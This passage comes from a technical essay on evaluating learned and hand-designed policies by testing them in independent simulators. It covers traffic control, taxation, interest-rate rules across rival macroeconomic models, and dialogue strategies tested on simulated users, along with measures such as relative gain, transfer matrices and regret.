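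The baseline's score should also be consistent from one experiment to the next. In *LightSim*, Su and Deng (2026) trained a controller for a single junction in their own fast simulator. They recorded its typical timings, about 20 seconds of green in one direction and 17.5 in the other, and replayed them in SUMO. The average delay was 27.5 seconds, compared with 135.9 under fixed timings of 30 seconds each way. But elsewhere in the paper, fixed timings at a single junction in SUMO gave a delay of 8.1 seconds. The two experiments may have measured delay differently, which makes it hard to judge the size of the improvement. The replay also tested the timings rather than the policy, since recorded timings can't react to traffic.

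### How a faulty port can look like exploitation

Suppose H advances by quarters, high earners receive their bonus in the first quarter of each even year, and the tester has switched off the option to delay it. The alternating tax should then collect 90 from a high earner over two years, as it did in T. But the policy needs the year number and the port passes it the quarter number, so the tax rate is 0% in odd-numbered quarters and 60% in even-numbered ones.

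A high earner's ordinary pay of 100, spread evenly over the eight quarters, still yields 30 in tax. The bonus arrives in the fifth quarter and is not taxed, so the total is 30. The alternating tax collected the same amount when high earners moved their bonuses to avoid it, so anyone who saw only the score would conclude that the policy had exploited T.

The baseline doesn't reveal this mistake, because a constant rate of 30% collects 60 however the port counts time. The tester also needs a policy that depends on the date and has a known result. For example, a hand-written schedule of 20% in odd years and 40% in even years should collect 70 when nobody can delay a bonus, but it collects 50 through the faulty port.

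Su and Deng encountered a similar ambiguity when they trained two learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, to control sixteen junctions in both LightSim and SUMO. PPO did better than DQN in LightSim but worse in SUMO. Su and Deng attribute the reversal to the code around each simulator, which gave the algorithms traffic densities in one and queue lengths in the other, and defined rewards and actions differently. This is plausible, but ruling out that the simulators themselves favour different algorithms would require a rerun with matched definitions.

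### Letting people adapt before scoring

The policy stays fixed during the test, but the simulated people usually need time to respond to it. If they keep the habits they formed under the baseline, the test measures only the policy's first effects.

Suppose nobody in H delays a bonus in the first two years of the alternating tax, half of the high earners do in the next two, and all of them do from then on. The tax collects 90 from each high earner in the first two years, an average of 60 in the next two, and 30 in every two-year period after that. A tester who stops after two years will find that the tax beats the baseline by 30. After six years it has collected the same total per high earner as the baseline, and from then on it falls behind. The tester should compute the main score only after behaviour settles, and report the early results separately, since real people would live through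 the transition too.

H's workers need the same opportunity to adapt to every policy in the comparison, including the baseline. If they have had a thousand rounds to learn how to avoid the new tax and none to learn how to avoid the old one, the comparison is biased in favour of the old tax.

Models with rational expectations have no separate learning period, because people in them understand the rule and respond to it immediately. When a language model plays a taxpayer, the tester must either describe the tax schedule in the prompt or let the taxpayer learn it from its bills. The tester should make these choices before the test, because otherwise they may be tempted to score the policy at whichever stage it scores best.

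### Why raw scores are not comparable

*UniLab* trained one walking policy in each of two physics simulators, MotrixSim and MuJoCoUni, and ran both policies in both simulators. The policy trained in MotrixSim scored 408 there and 405 in MuJoCoUni. The policy trained in MuJoCoUni scored 354 in both. Changing simulators therefore made little difference to either policy, and both completed all 100 trials in each simulator. Each policy kept the reward formula of its own training simulator, so the first policy's higher scores don't show that it walks better.

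Percentage gains can be just as misleading, because they depend on which vehicles are counted. Su and Deng counted how many vehicles got through a network of sixteen junctions in an hour. LightSim's best controller let 19,243 vehicles through, compared with 18,523 under fixed timings, a gain of 3.9%. But both counts include about 16,200 vehicles on bypass roads that have no signals. Without the bypass vehicles, the same 720 extra vehicles are a gain of about 31%.

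### Relative gain

It is more informative to compare a policy's improvement with the largest improvement that anyone can find in the same simulator. The *relative gain* of policy π in H is

G_H(π) = (J_H(π) − J_H(b)) / (J_H(π*_H) − J_H(b)),

where b is the baseline and π*_H is the best policy found by optimizing in H. The tester carries out this optimization for comparison only, and doesn't show the resulting policy to the designers. A relative gain of 0 means that π does no better than the baseline, and 1 means that it matches the best policy found. Below 0, it is worse than the baseline. Adding the same number to every score in H, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the relative gain unchanged, so bypass vehicles no longer matter.

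Here is an invented example with two policies, A and B, both trained in T.

| Policy | Score in T | Relative gain in T | Score in H | Relative gain in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| A | 120 | 1.0 | 78 | −0.13 |
| B | 112 | 0.6 | 88 | 0.53 |
| Best found | 120 (A itself) | 1.0 | 95 | 1.0 |

B scores 112 in T and 88 in H, but the baseline also scores 20 points lower in H. B achieves 12 of a possible 20 points of improvement over the baseline in T and 8 of a possible 15 in H, so its share of the possible improvement changes little, from 60% to 53%. A achieves all 20 points in T, so a designer who had only T would have chosen it, but it scores 2 points below the baseline in H.

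The result depends on how well the tester searches H. If the search had stopped at a policy scoring 90, B's relative gain would have been 0.8. In Mei and colleagues' results for a junction in Cologne, an algorithm called IDQN had an average travel time of 50 seconds after 200 rounds of training in SUMO, while another, MAPG, was above 1,100. Fixed timings achieved between 109 and 257 seconds, so a tester who relied on MAPG would have a "best" policy worse than the baseline and a meaningless relative gain. It is safer to try several algorithms and random seeds, use at least as much computing power as the designers used in T, and count the policies under test as candidates for the best policy.

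π*_H should also be the same kind of policy as the ones under test. Taylor and Wieland normally compare an interest-rate rule with the best rule of the same form in the test model. When they compared one simple rule with the best rule of a more flexible form, its shortfall roughly tripled.

Relative gain is unreliable when there is little to gain. In one of Mei and colleagues' CityFlow networks, nine out of ten controllers got exactly 1,473 vehicles through, although their average travel times ranged from 134 to 228 seconds. Dividing by the best improvement in vehicle numbers would give a meaningless result in that network, so the tester should always report the attainable improvement in its original units as well. In an economic example from Taylor and Wieland, changing the rule increased the loss in one model by 229%, but the loss was so small that the increase hardly mattered.

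A policy can be good even if its relative gain is well below 1. The search for π*_H can exploit H's errors, just as the search for A exploited T's, so part of the best score in H may be illusory. B's relative gain of 0.53 could represent most of the improvement available in reality.

### Reading the transfer matrix

With several simulators, the tester can optimize a policy in each one and run it in all the others. The results form a *transfer matrix*, with a row for each training simulator and a column for each test simulator. The next table shows relative gains, with B as an extra row. It adds a third simulator, K, in which the baseline scores 50 and the best policy found scores 60.

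| Policy | Tested in T | Tested in H | Tested in K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the best found in T | 1.0 | −0.13 | 0.9 |
| Best found in H | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Best found in K | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| B, also trained in T | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.5 |

The policy optimized in T does well in K, and vice versa, but both fail in H, so T and K may share an error. The policy optimized in H does fairly well in all three, so H may include a response that T and K lack, such as tax avoidance. Policies that ignore avoidance would fail in H, while a policy that copes with it can still work in simulators where nobody avoids tax.

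Most patterns have more than one explanation.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Another explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| One policy does well only where it was trained | It exploits errors in its training simulator | It suits real conditions that the other simulators leave out |
| Every policy from elsewhere fails in one simulator | That simulator includes a response the others lack | The port is faulty, or that simulator is wrong |
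| Policies transfer from H to T but not from T to H | H is the more demanding test | T gives most policies similar scores |
| Policies transfer within groups of simulators but not between them | Each group shares code or assumptions | The groups describe different real conditions |
| Policies do well everywhere | The gain doesn't depend on anything the simulators disagree about | All the simulators share an error |

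Schatzmann and colleagues found the one-way pattern when they trained a dialogue strategy on each of three simulated users. The strategy trained on the simplest user did badly on the two more sophisticated ones. The strategies trained on those two did well on the simplest user, which the researchers took as a sign that strategies learned with a good simulated user generalize. But all three strategies had statistically indistinguishable scores on the simplest user, so doing well there is weak evidence of generalization.

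Some tests produce no score. In certain economic models, for example, an interest-rate rule can lead to *multiple equilibria*, meaning that the rule does not determine a single stable path for the economy. The tester should mark such a result as a failure in the matrix, because leaving the cell blank would raise the policy's average.

### Average, worst case and regret

If the designers want a single number for each policy, it should exclude the result from the training simulator. Averaged over all three simulators, A has a relative gain of 0.59 and B has 0.54, but A's average includes its perfect score in T. Over H and K alone, A averages 0.38 and B averages 0.52.

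*Regret* is the number of points a policy loses compared with the best policy found in the same simulator. This table compares several ways to summarize scores across simulators H and K. Policy A scores 78 in H and 59 in K, and policy B scores 88 in H and 55 in K.

| Summary | A | B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average relative gain | 0.38 | 0.52 | B |
| Average relative gain after adding two copies of K | 0.64 | 0.51 | A |
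| Lowest relative gain | −0.13 | 0.50 | B |
| Lowest raw score | 59 | 55 | A |
| Largest regret | 17 | 7 | B |

An average across simulators depends on which ones are available. Adding two rewrites of K would change the winner from B to A without adding any information about people. Levin and colleagues point out that minimizing the average loss across models amounts to believing equally in each model. A tester who knows that some simulators are closely related can give each family the same total weight.

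Adding copies of a simulator doesn't change the lowest relative gain, but a single bad simulator can, and it can rule out every policy. The lowest raw score is a poor way to choose between A and B here. A ranks higher on it only because every policy scores low in K, where A beats B by 4 points, and the 10 points by which B beats A in H don't count.

Regret corrects for how hard each simulator is, but a point in H may not be worth the same as a point in K. Dividing regret by the attainable improvement solves this, and the result is just one minus the relative gain:

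(J_H(π*_H) − J_H(π)) / (J_H(π*_H) − J_H(b)) = 1 − G_H(π).

The policy with the smallest worst-case regret on this scale therefore also has the highest worst-case relative gain. For a policy that would be hard to reverse, it seems sensible to first require a minimum relative gain in every credible simulator, then use the average gain to choose among the policies that meet it. Publishing the whole matrix lets readers apply a different rule.

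### Variation between runs and between simulators

Part of any difference in scores is due to chance. Suppose each average score in H has a standard error of 1 point, and the runs for different policies are independent. The difference between two policies' average scores then has a standard error of about 1.4 points. B's 8-point lead over the baseline is clear, but A's 2-point deficit could easily be due to chance. The tester can conclude that A has lost its 20-point advantage, but not that A is worse than the baseline.

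Starting every policy from the same conditions makes comparisons more precise. *PrimeSim* (2026) used the same 300 initial states for every policy, in both a learned simulator and a conventional one. If two policies' scores on matched runs have a correlation of ρ, comparing them with the same precision takes 1 − ρ times as many matched runs as independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, 90 matched runs per policy are as precise as 450 independent ones.

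More runs can't reduce the variation between simulators. Suppose the tester draws k simulators at random and runs a policy n times in each. If relative gain varies with standard deviation σ_S between simulators and σ_R between runs, the average has a standard error of

√(σ_S²/k + σ_R²/(kn)).

If a policy's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 between simulators (σ_S) and 1 between runs in the same simulator (σ_R), the average over three simulators with 100 runs each has a standard error of 0.18. Increasing the runs to 10,000 per simulator only lowers it to 0.17, while using six simulators with 100 runs each lowers it to 0.13.

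Close agreement between seeds can be especially misleading. Su and Deng trained PPO with five seeds at a single junction in LightSim, and the average reward was −6.89 with a standard deviation of 0.00. They explain that LightSim is deterministic by default, so every seed converged to the same result. When they made arrivals random and added a delay each time a light turned green, the standard deviation rose to 1.21. A reader who took the original zero as the margin of error would be far too confident in the result.

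### What it means to pass in every simulator

Even if a tester could draw simulators at random, the 95% upper bound on a policy's failure rate would fall only slowly as the number of simulators it passed in, k, grew:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Simulators, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |

So even ten passes out of ten are compatible with failure in a quarter of all such simulators.

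The bound is too low when simulators share errors, because it is calculated as if every pass were independent. If the ten simulators came from two families whose members always agree, the ten passes would count as only two, and the bound would rise to 78%.

Testing on more simulators does not expose an error that all of them share. If there is a 30% chance that every available simulator has the error a worthless policy exploits, the policy has at least a 30% chance of passing all the tests, however many simulators the tester uses.

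## Economic policy rules tested in rival models

Economists were running interest-rate rules in several rival models by the 1990s. A central bank can't test a rule on a real economy before adopting it, and models of the same economy differ on how firms set prices and how people form expectations. Economists usually optimize a rule in one model and then run it, unchanged, in the others. Most of these rules have only two to four coefficients, so optimizing them leaves far less room to exploit a model than reinforcement learning does. Even so, some of the rules fail badly in other models.

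### How economists write and score a rule

Most of the rules in these studies are close to this form:

i_t = ρ i_{t−1} + (1 − ρ)(r* + π_t) + α(π_t − π*) + β y_t.

Here i_t is this quarter's interest rate, π_t is current or forecast inflation, π* is the inflation target, y_t is the output gap, and r* is the average interest rate after subtracting inflation. The coefficients α and β set how strongly the central bank responds to inflation and to the output gap. The coefficient ρ sets how much of last quarter's rate carries over, which economists call *interest-rate smoothing*.

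Suppose r* and the inflation target are both 2%, α and β are both 0.5, and there is no smoothing. With inflation on target and no output gap, the interest rate is 4%. If inflation rises to 3% and output is 1% above potential, the rate rises to 2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 6%.

The score is a *loss*, so lower is better:

L = Var(π) + λ Var(y).

The loss is the variance of inflation plus λ times the variance of the output gap. Economists usually also limit or penalize abrupt changes in the interest rate, since a rule that produces wild swings would be impractical. They often report *excess loss*, the percentage by which a rule's loss exceeds that of a good rule for the same model. Unlike relative gain, it doesn't involve a baseline policy.

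By one version of the score in Levin and Williams's *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (2003), the loss in the United States was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. Levin and Williams therefore consider an excess loss of 25% or even 50% satisfactory, and one well above 100% unacceptable.

A rule can also fail by allowing multiple equilibria. Suppose people start to expect higher inflation for no good reason. If they also expect the central bank to raise its interest rate by more than the rise in inflation, they spend less because they expect real borrowing costs to rise, and the inflation never arrives. But if the rule responds too weakly or too late, expected inflation lowers real borrowing costs, so people spend more and prices rise as they expected. The economy can then follow many different paths, and output and inflation can swing for reasons unrelated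 to economic conditions.

### Simple and complicated rules

Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, compared rules in four models of the United States economy: the Fuhrer–Moore model, John Taylor's multicountry model, the Federal Reserve staff's model, and a smaller model called MSR. They favoured rules in which inflation and the output gap determine the change in the interest rate (ρ equal to one). When they optimized such a rule in one model, it came very close to the best attainable results in each of the other three.

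Rules that used more variables or more past values did essentially no better than simpler rules in the model they were designed for, and they typically did poorly in the others because the extra coefficients had fitted them to details of that one model.

In a 2001 working paper published in 2003, Levin and colleagues added a small theoretical model to the same four models to study whether a central bank should respond to forecasts instead of current conditions. They began with ten forecast-based rules from earlier research. Six gave multiple equilibria in at least one of the four estimated models, and only two avoided them in all five models.

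Two of the failed rules were tuned in a model by Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson in which people's expectations follow past inflation. In the five-model study, where people look ahead, both rules gave multiple equilibria in every model except Fuhrer–Moore. This problem cannot arise in the Rudebusch–Svensson model, because it occurs only when expectations of the future affect the present.

### A rule that worked only at home

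Levin and colleagues then optimized forecast-based rules in each of the four estimated models and ran them in the other three. The most reliable group of rules responded to inflation averaged over four quarters and to the output gap. No rule in this group had a loss more than 70% above that of the best simple rule based on current data in the test model.

They also tried leaving out the response to output. Some economists had argued that a central bank could stabilize output by responding only to a forecast of inflation far enough ahead. The next table shows the excess loss of two rules optimized in the Fuhrer–Moore model with an output weight of 1/3.

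| Rule | Fuhrer–Moore | Federal Reserve staff | MSR | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to inflation and output | −1% | 5% | 27% | 12% |
| Responds to inflation only | 2% | Multiple equilibria | Multiple equilibria | Multiple equilibria |

A designer with only the Fuhrer–Moore model would have seen a simpler rule perform almost as well, and would have had no evidence that it would fail in all three of the other estimated models.

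The rule without an output response uses an inflation forecast 18 quarters ahead. In the Fuhrer–Moore model, inflation is so persistent that a forecast four years ahead closely follows current inflation, so responding to one is much like responding to the other. In models where inflation fades faster, the distant forecast can stay near the target even while inflation is high. The interest rate then barely responds to a burst of inflation that people expect next year, and that expectation can be self-fulfilling.

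Raising the coefficient on the forecast doesn't solve this, and can make it worse. For the small theoretical model there is an exact condition when the central bank responds to inflation one quarter ahead. The rule gives a single stable path only if α is above a lower limit, which is zero when β is zero, and below

2ρ + (1 + δ)(2 + 2ρ + σβ)/(σφ).

Here δ is how much firms value the future, σ is how strongly spending responds to the interest rate, and φ is how strongly inflation responds to the output gap. With the study's values (0.99, 1.59 and 0.096), the upper limit is about 26 when ρ and β are zero. Setting the output response β to 1 raises the limit to about 47, and setting ρ to 1 instead raises it to about 54.

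Hardly any central bank would choose an α above 26. But for a forecast two quarters ahead, no value of α is safe without a high degree of smoothing, and longer horizons make the problem worse. Smoothing and a response to the current output gap therefore both help a rule transfer, because they tie the interest rate to existing conditions.

When a forecast-based rule is tested in another model, the tester must also choose which model makes the forecasts. In the main test, Levin and colleagues gave each rule accurate forecasts from the model it was being tested in. This favors the rules, since a central bank that designed its rule with a wrong model may well forecast with that model too. They repeated the test with forecasts from the rule's original model, in the five pairs of models where this was possible. Most results got worse. One rule moved from MSR to Taylor's model had no excess loss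 with accurate forecasts but a 45% excess loss with forecasts from MSR, the highest in this test. Some rules moved from the Fuhrer–Moore model to MSR did better with the wrong forecasts, so testing a policy with perfect information doesn't always overstate its performance.

Levin and colleagues finally recommended a single rule,

i_t = i_{t−1} + 0.4(π_{t+4} − π*) + 0.4 y_t,

in which π_{t+4} is the smoothed inflation forecast for a year ahead. With output weights of 1/3 and 1, its excess loss was no more than 20% in any of the five models. They had chosen its coefficients by minimizing the average loss across all five, however, so these are training scores and no model was left to test it on. All five models also assume rational expectations, so even a held-out member of the group would not have shown whether the rule depends on that assumption.

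### Models that differ on expectations

Levin and Williams chose three models that differ in whether inflation and output depend on expectations, the past, or both. In the forward-looking model, inflation and output depend only on current shocks and expectations of the future. In Rudebusch and Svensson's backward-looking model, they depend only on the past. In the third, based on work by Jeffrey Fuhrer, they depend on both, because people look ahead but change their spending and prices slowly.

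The next table shows the excess loss of simple rules compared with the best possible policy in each model. Output and inflation have equal weight in the loss, and changes in the interest rate have half that weight. The last row is a compromise rule that minimizes the average loss across the three models.

| Rule optimized in | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|
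| Forward-looking model | 4% | 48% | Unstable |
| Mixed model | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Backward-looking model | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| All three | 26% | 15% | 12% |

The rule from the backward-looking model is acceptable in the other two models, but their rules are disastrous in the backward-looking one. The difference comes from interest-rate smoothing. The forward-looking model's best rule has ρ = 1.5, so a deviation in the interest rate would grow by half each quarter if nothing else changed. People in that model foresee the coming increases and adjust at once, which brings inflation down before the rate has moved far. In the backward-looking model, expected future policy has no effect, and the interest rate affects inflation only after a long delay. By the time inflation falls, the rate has moved too far, and the swings get larger.

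Rudebusch and Svensson had already found that rules with ρ equal to one are typically unstable in their model too. Levin and colleagues recommended a rule of this type after testing five models. Adding a sixth model with rational expectations would probably have made the recommendation look stronger without exposing the problem.

The compromise rule works because moderate smoothing does little harm in any of the three models. Levin and Williams call this *fault tolerance*, an engineering term, and measure it by changing one coefficient at a time to see how quickly the loss rises. The loss changes fairly little as long as ρ stays below about 0.75.

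When the central bank cares only about inflation, a compromise rule that responds moderately to the output gap performs poorly in all three models. In the backward-looking model, the interest rate affects inflation only through output, so a good rule has to respond strongly to the gap. In the other two models, policy also works directly through expectations, and a good rule hardly responds to the gap at all.

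The method of combining the models matters too. Levin and Williams also searched for the rule with the smallest worst-case raw loss. In the case shown in the table, this raised the excess loss in the backward-looking model from 12% to 89%. The mixed model has a large loss under any rule, so the search allowed the loss in the backward-looking model to rise to the same level.

They then ran the compromise rules in five models that they had not used to choose the coefficients, a test the five-model study had not done. Four were the estimated models from the earlier work. The fifth was a later model by Rudebusch, similar to the backward-looking one but with some forward-looking elements. Excess losses ranged from 3% to 68% when output had a positive weight, and from 26% to 200% when it had none.

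For a central bank that cares about output, this is a reasonable pass by Levin and Williams's own standard, but the results depend on how closely related the test model is. Excess losses are at most 14% in Rudebusch's later model, which is closely related, and range from 26% to 68% in the four less closely related models. The researchers had also spent years optimizing rules in those four models and knew that moderate smoothing and an output response tend to work there. They fitted no coefficients to the four models, but this experience may have influenced what kind of rule they tried.

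### Why the advice on smoothing conflicts

Taylor and Wieland compared three models with rational expectations: Taylor's multicountry model, the Smets–Wouters model, and one by Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Charles Evans. In all three, if the central bank unexpectedly raises its rate by one percentage point, output falls by about 0.35% at its lowest point, which it reaches within about a year. Rules optimized for one model nevertheless transfer poorly to the others when output and inflation have equal weight.

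Taylor and Wieland compare each rule with the best rule of the same form in the test model. They measure the damage as the rise in the standard deviation of inflation that would increase the loss by the same amount. The next table shows the results for two of the models.

| What the rule responds to | From Taylor's model to Smets–Wouters | From Smets–Wouters to Taylor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation and output gap | 0.17 | 0.86 |
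| Inflation, output gap and last interest rate | 5.41 | 3.20 |
| Inflation, output growth and last interest rate | 0.66 | 1.05 |
| Inflation, current and last output gap, and last interest rate | 7.18 | 2.71 |

A figure of 7.18 means that if the standard deviation of inflation were 2 percentage points under the best rule, the four-coefficient rule from Taylor's model would do as much harm as raising that standard deviation to 9.18 points. In the third model, the same rule gives multiple equilibria. But that model includes only a few of the shocks that affect a real economy, and Taylor and Wieland caution against relying on it to design policy.

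The simplest rule, which has no smoothing, transfers best in this table. In the 1999 study, by contrast, rules with full smoothing transferred well and beat rules without it in all four models. The results conflict partly because the output gap is relative to a trend in Taylor's model but relative to potential output, which moves with economic shocks, in the Smets–Wouters model.

In the Smets–Wouters model, the best four-coefficient rule has coefficients of 1.63 on the current output gap and −1.62 on the previous quarter's, so it responds almost entirely to the change in the gap. In Taylor's model, the corresponding coefficients are 0.41 and 0.19, so the rule responds to the gap's level. Smoothing probably makes each rule perform even worse in the other model, because a rule that carries over nearly all of last quarter's interest rate accumulates its responses to many quarters of a gap it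 was not designed for.

The third row of the table supports this explanation. Its rules keep the smoothing but replace the output gap with output growth relative to trend, so the difference in definitions no longer matters. The figure for the rule from Taylor's model falls from 5.41 to 0.66, so smoothing alone can't explain the poor transfer.

The comparison also favours the simplest rules, because each rule is compared only with the best rule of its own form. Taylor and Wieland repeated it using the best four-coefficient rule in the test model as the standard for every rule. The smoothed growth rules then do slightly better, scoring 1.21 and 2.28, while the rules without smoothing score 1.53 and 2.64. Taylor and Wieland's results are good evidence against moving a smoothed output-gap rule between models that define the gap differently, but weak evidence against smoothing in general. Levin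 and Williams's separate objection to heavy smoothing doesn't depend on the gap, since the problem arises when people fail to look ahead.

The findings also conflict when the central bank cares only about inflation. Taylor and Wieland found that rules transfer quite well in this case, while Levin and Williams found no acceptable compromise. None of Taylor and Wieland's three models is backward-looking, so policy can act through expectations in all of them. The choice of test models can affect whether a goal looks safe or risky.

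Averaging helped here too. When Taylor and Wieland fitted the four-coefficient rule to all three models together, its figure fell from 7.18 to 0.47 in the Smets–Wouters model, though it was still 1.28 in Taylor's model. They then tested the averaged rules in a fourth model, by Ferre De Graeve, which has a more detailed financial sector. The rules still performed well, and adding this model to the average hardly changed the coefficients. De Graeve's model is the same general type as two of the first three, so this mainly tested the rules against a different financial sector.

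When choosing a held-out simulator, how similarly two models respond to a surprise rate rise can be a poor guide to whether rules will transfer between them. In the five-model study, suitably designed rules transferred well even though the effects of a surprise rise differed widely in timing. Many rules did not transfer between the three models in Taylor and Wieland's study, where the effects were nearly identical. A surprise rate rise is one event, but a rule has to deal with every shock in the model, and these three models differ in their other shocks and in how those affect potential output.

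### A large archive with many relatives

Even a single institution's model can change enough to alter the best policy. Tetlow (2012), in *Real-time Model Uncertainty in the United States*, examined 46 successive versions of the Federal Reserve's main model. Important properties differed between versions, and so did the best coefficients for simple rules. Many rules that earlier research had called robust proved unsatisfactory, though some would have performed relatively well. A rule's score may therefore depend on which version of the model is used to test it.

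Researchers now have plenty of models to choose from. The Macroeconomic Model Data Base, the archive Wieland and colleagues built at Goethe University Frankfurt, held 38 models in January 2011, and *MMB release 3.4.1* brought the total to 169 in December 2025.

The number of independent tests is much smaller than 169. The December release added eight models from six papers. Two of the papers contributed two models each, which differ in the measure of inflation the central bank targets. That measure is part of the policy rule, which a tester replaces, so the two models in each pair may become identical during the test. The 2011 list also included several versions of the Federal Reserve's model and of the Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans model.

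Models from different teams may also share errors because the teams fitted them to the same history. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) traces this problem for two numbers used in most monetary policy calculations: how strongly inflation responds to the state of the economy, and how strongly the central bank responds to inflation. The better a central bank stabilizes inflation, the weaker the first response looks in the data. The second is hard to measure because a good rule works partly through what the central bank would do in situations it prevents, which never appear in the data. Errors in the two estimates are therefore linked, and the linked errors carry into any calculation that uses both.

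Some economists would give better-supported models more weight. Deák, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Robust Monetary Policy Using Prediction Pools*, object that a rule can do well in all but one model and still be a poor choice if the exception fits the data best. They choose weights w by maximizing

Σ_t log(Σ_i w_i p_i(t)),

where p_i(t) is the probability density that model i, using earlier data, gave to what happened in period t. A model with a poor average record can still earn some weight if it forecast well in periods when the others did badly. In their application, these weights led to more smoothing and stronger responses than weights based on how well each model fitted past data.

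This is more defensible than counting all 169 models equally, but forecasting well under past policy doesn't guarantee accuracy under a new rule, as Lucas argued. Also, the three models in the application are the Smets–Wouters model and two extensions of it with different financial sectors, so reweighting them can't correct a mistake in the part they share.

### Learned economic policies

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train tax and interest-rate policies in several simulators, but none appears to have published a test of a finished policy, without changing it, in a simulator that another team built independently.

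The closest results are useful checks, but none tests a learned policy against another team's assumptions and code together. The online experiment for *The AI Economist* and EconGym's interchangeable households change the people but keep the rest of the economy. The tax experiment in *ADAGE* used another team's economic model, but only to train new policies.

Suitable simulators do exist. Four of the main ones are these:

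| Simulator | Policies it can test | Close relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation, used for *The AI Economist* | Tax rates by income bracket | EconoJax, a rewrite |
| TaxAI | Taxes on households that work and save | The tax economy in *ADAGE*, and EconGym, which has the same lead researcher |
| EconGym | Taxes, pensions and interest rates | TaxAI |
| ABIDES-Economist | A flat income tax and an interest rate | *ADAGE*, also from JP Morgan |

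Foundation and TaxAI look like the best pair for a first test of a tax, since they come from separate teams and model work and saving differently. The main obstacle is that a learned planner relies on details of its own simulated economy, some of which have no equivalent in other simulators, whereas an interest-rate rule needs only a few standard statistics. The tester could record the planner's final tax schedule and run it unchanged in the second simulator, except for rescaling the income brackets as the researchers did for their human players. This would test the schedule but not the planner's ability to adjust it.

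A learned interest-rate policy could be tested more easily on the models in the economists' archive. The designer would fit a simple linear rule to the policy's decisions, check that the rule performs about as well in the training simulator, and run it in a varied selection of the 169 models. The test could also reveal multiple equilibria, a failure that may never appear in a simulator whose households learn by trial and error, because those households don't work out in advance what the central bank will do.

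Researchers at the University of Oxford have worked on making learned policies less fragile before any such test. Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues, who found that small changes to a macroeconomic simulator weakened ordinary learned policies, use *adversarial training*. A second program, the adversary, alters the simulator within set limits to make the policy score badly, while the policy learns to score well anyway. In general terms, the search looks for

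max_π min_θ J_θ(π),

where θ ranges over the alterations the adversary may make and J_θ(π) is the policy's score after the alteration. This is stricter than training on random variations, because the adversary looks for the ones that do most damage.

What the training can achieve depends on what the adversary is allowed to change. Suppose the adversary can change wages, skills and bonus sizes in the simulator that produced the alternating tax. It can reduce the tax's advantage by shrinking the bonuses, but it can't let high earners delay them, because the simulator has no such action. The search would still select the alternating tax as long as any bonus remained.

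Interest-rate rules are a real example of the same difficulty. Marc Giannoni looked for rules that would still work if the forward-looking model's coefficients were wrong, and found that they should smooth the interest rate even more than the model's ordinary best policy does. Levin and Williams found that such heavily smoothed rules perform poorly in the mixed model and are always unstable in the backward-looking one, so protecting the rule against errors within one model had made it less suitable for the rival models.

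## Dialogue and driving policies tested on other simulated people

A dialogue policy that can choose among hundreds of actions at every turn can exploit a model's mistakes in many more ways than an interest-rate rule can, and so can a neural network that steers a car. Researchers have tested both kinds of policy on simulated people not used in training, and some dialogue policies on real people too.

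### Three simulated travellers

Schatzmann and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2005. They fitted three simulated users to 697 recorded conversations in which 97 people booked travel through four hand-written systems. All three simulated users represent the meaning of what is said, such as "destination: London", but not the wording.

The simplest, the *Bigram* model, uses only the system's last action to choose a reply, in proportion to how often real users gave that reply after the same action. The *Levin* model allows only replies that make sense after the system's action. When the system asks for a destination, for example, the model uses one probability for whether the user names a city and others for how many further details the user volunteers. The *Pietquin* model adds a goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction, so its users are less likely to ask for London in one turn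 and Paris in the next.

The dialogue strategy had to obtain and confirm the origin, destination, date and time of a flight. Each detail could be unknown, known or confirmed, which made 3⁴ = 81 possible situations. For each situation, the strategy specified whether to ask for each detail, confirm it explicitly ("Did you say London?"), confirm it implicitly by mentioning London in passing, or leave it alone. In training, it earned 20 points for a complete booking and lost one point for each action.

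The test used a finer scale, which gave 25 points for each detail obtained and another 25 for confirming it, and deducted one point per action. The strategy trained on Bigram users scored 129.9 with those users, while the best hand-written system scored 108.2. With Pietquin users, the same learned strategy scored 62.9.

The strategy had exploited a weakness in the Bigram model. In many situations, it only confirmed details implicitly, without asking anything. People in the recordings had often replied to turns containing an implicit confirmation, but those turns could also include a question. The Bigram model learned only that implicit confirmations get replies, so its users replied even when there was no question. Pietquin users mostly say nothing when a system mentions the right city in passing, so the strategy could spend several turns repeating details to someone who didn't answer. Each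 wasted action loses one point, so a fall of 67 points means dozens of wasted actions in a typical conversation, or bookings that ended with details missing.

The comparison with the hand-written system is less sound. That system scored 108.2 with real people in the recordings, while the learned strategy scored 129.9 with simulated ones. We can't tell how much of the 20% improvement is due to easier users. Running the hand-written system with each simulated user would have given a proper baseline.

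The choice of held-out user model also matters. All three learned strategies scored about the same with Bigram users, so testing on those users would not have revealed the flawed one.

### A mistake in all three models

Every learned strategy opens by asking for all four details at once. On average, they ask for more than 90% of the missing details in any situation, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-written systems. Schatzmann and colleagues expect that with real callers, asking for this much at once would lead the system to mishear more answers and more people to hang up. None of the three simulated users models these effects, so the cross-tests could not penalize a strategy for overloading people.

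The shared recordings may be the reason. The hand-written systems asked for fewer than half of the missing details at a time, so the recordings contain little evidence of how people react to four questions at once. All three models had to extrapolate, and a fourth model fitted to the same recordings would probably have had the same gap. Even without a score, a designer could have noticed the problem by listing what the learned strategies do that the recorded systems rarely did.

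Schatzmann and colleagues also devised a check that needs no simulated user. For each of 643 recorded conversations, they measured how closely the system had followed a learned strategy, then looked at whether the closest matches also scored best. If the recorded system took actions a₁ to aₙ, its similarity to the strategy is

Sim = (1/n) Σ 1/rank(aᵢ),

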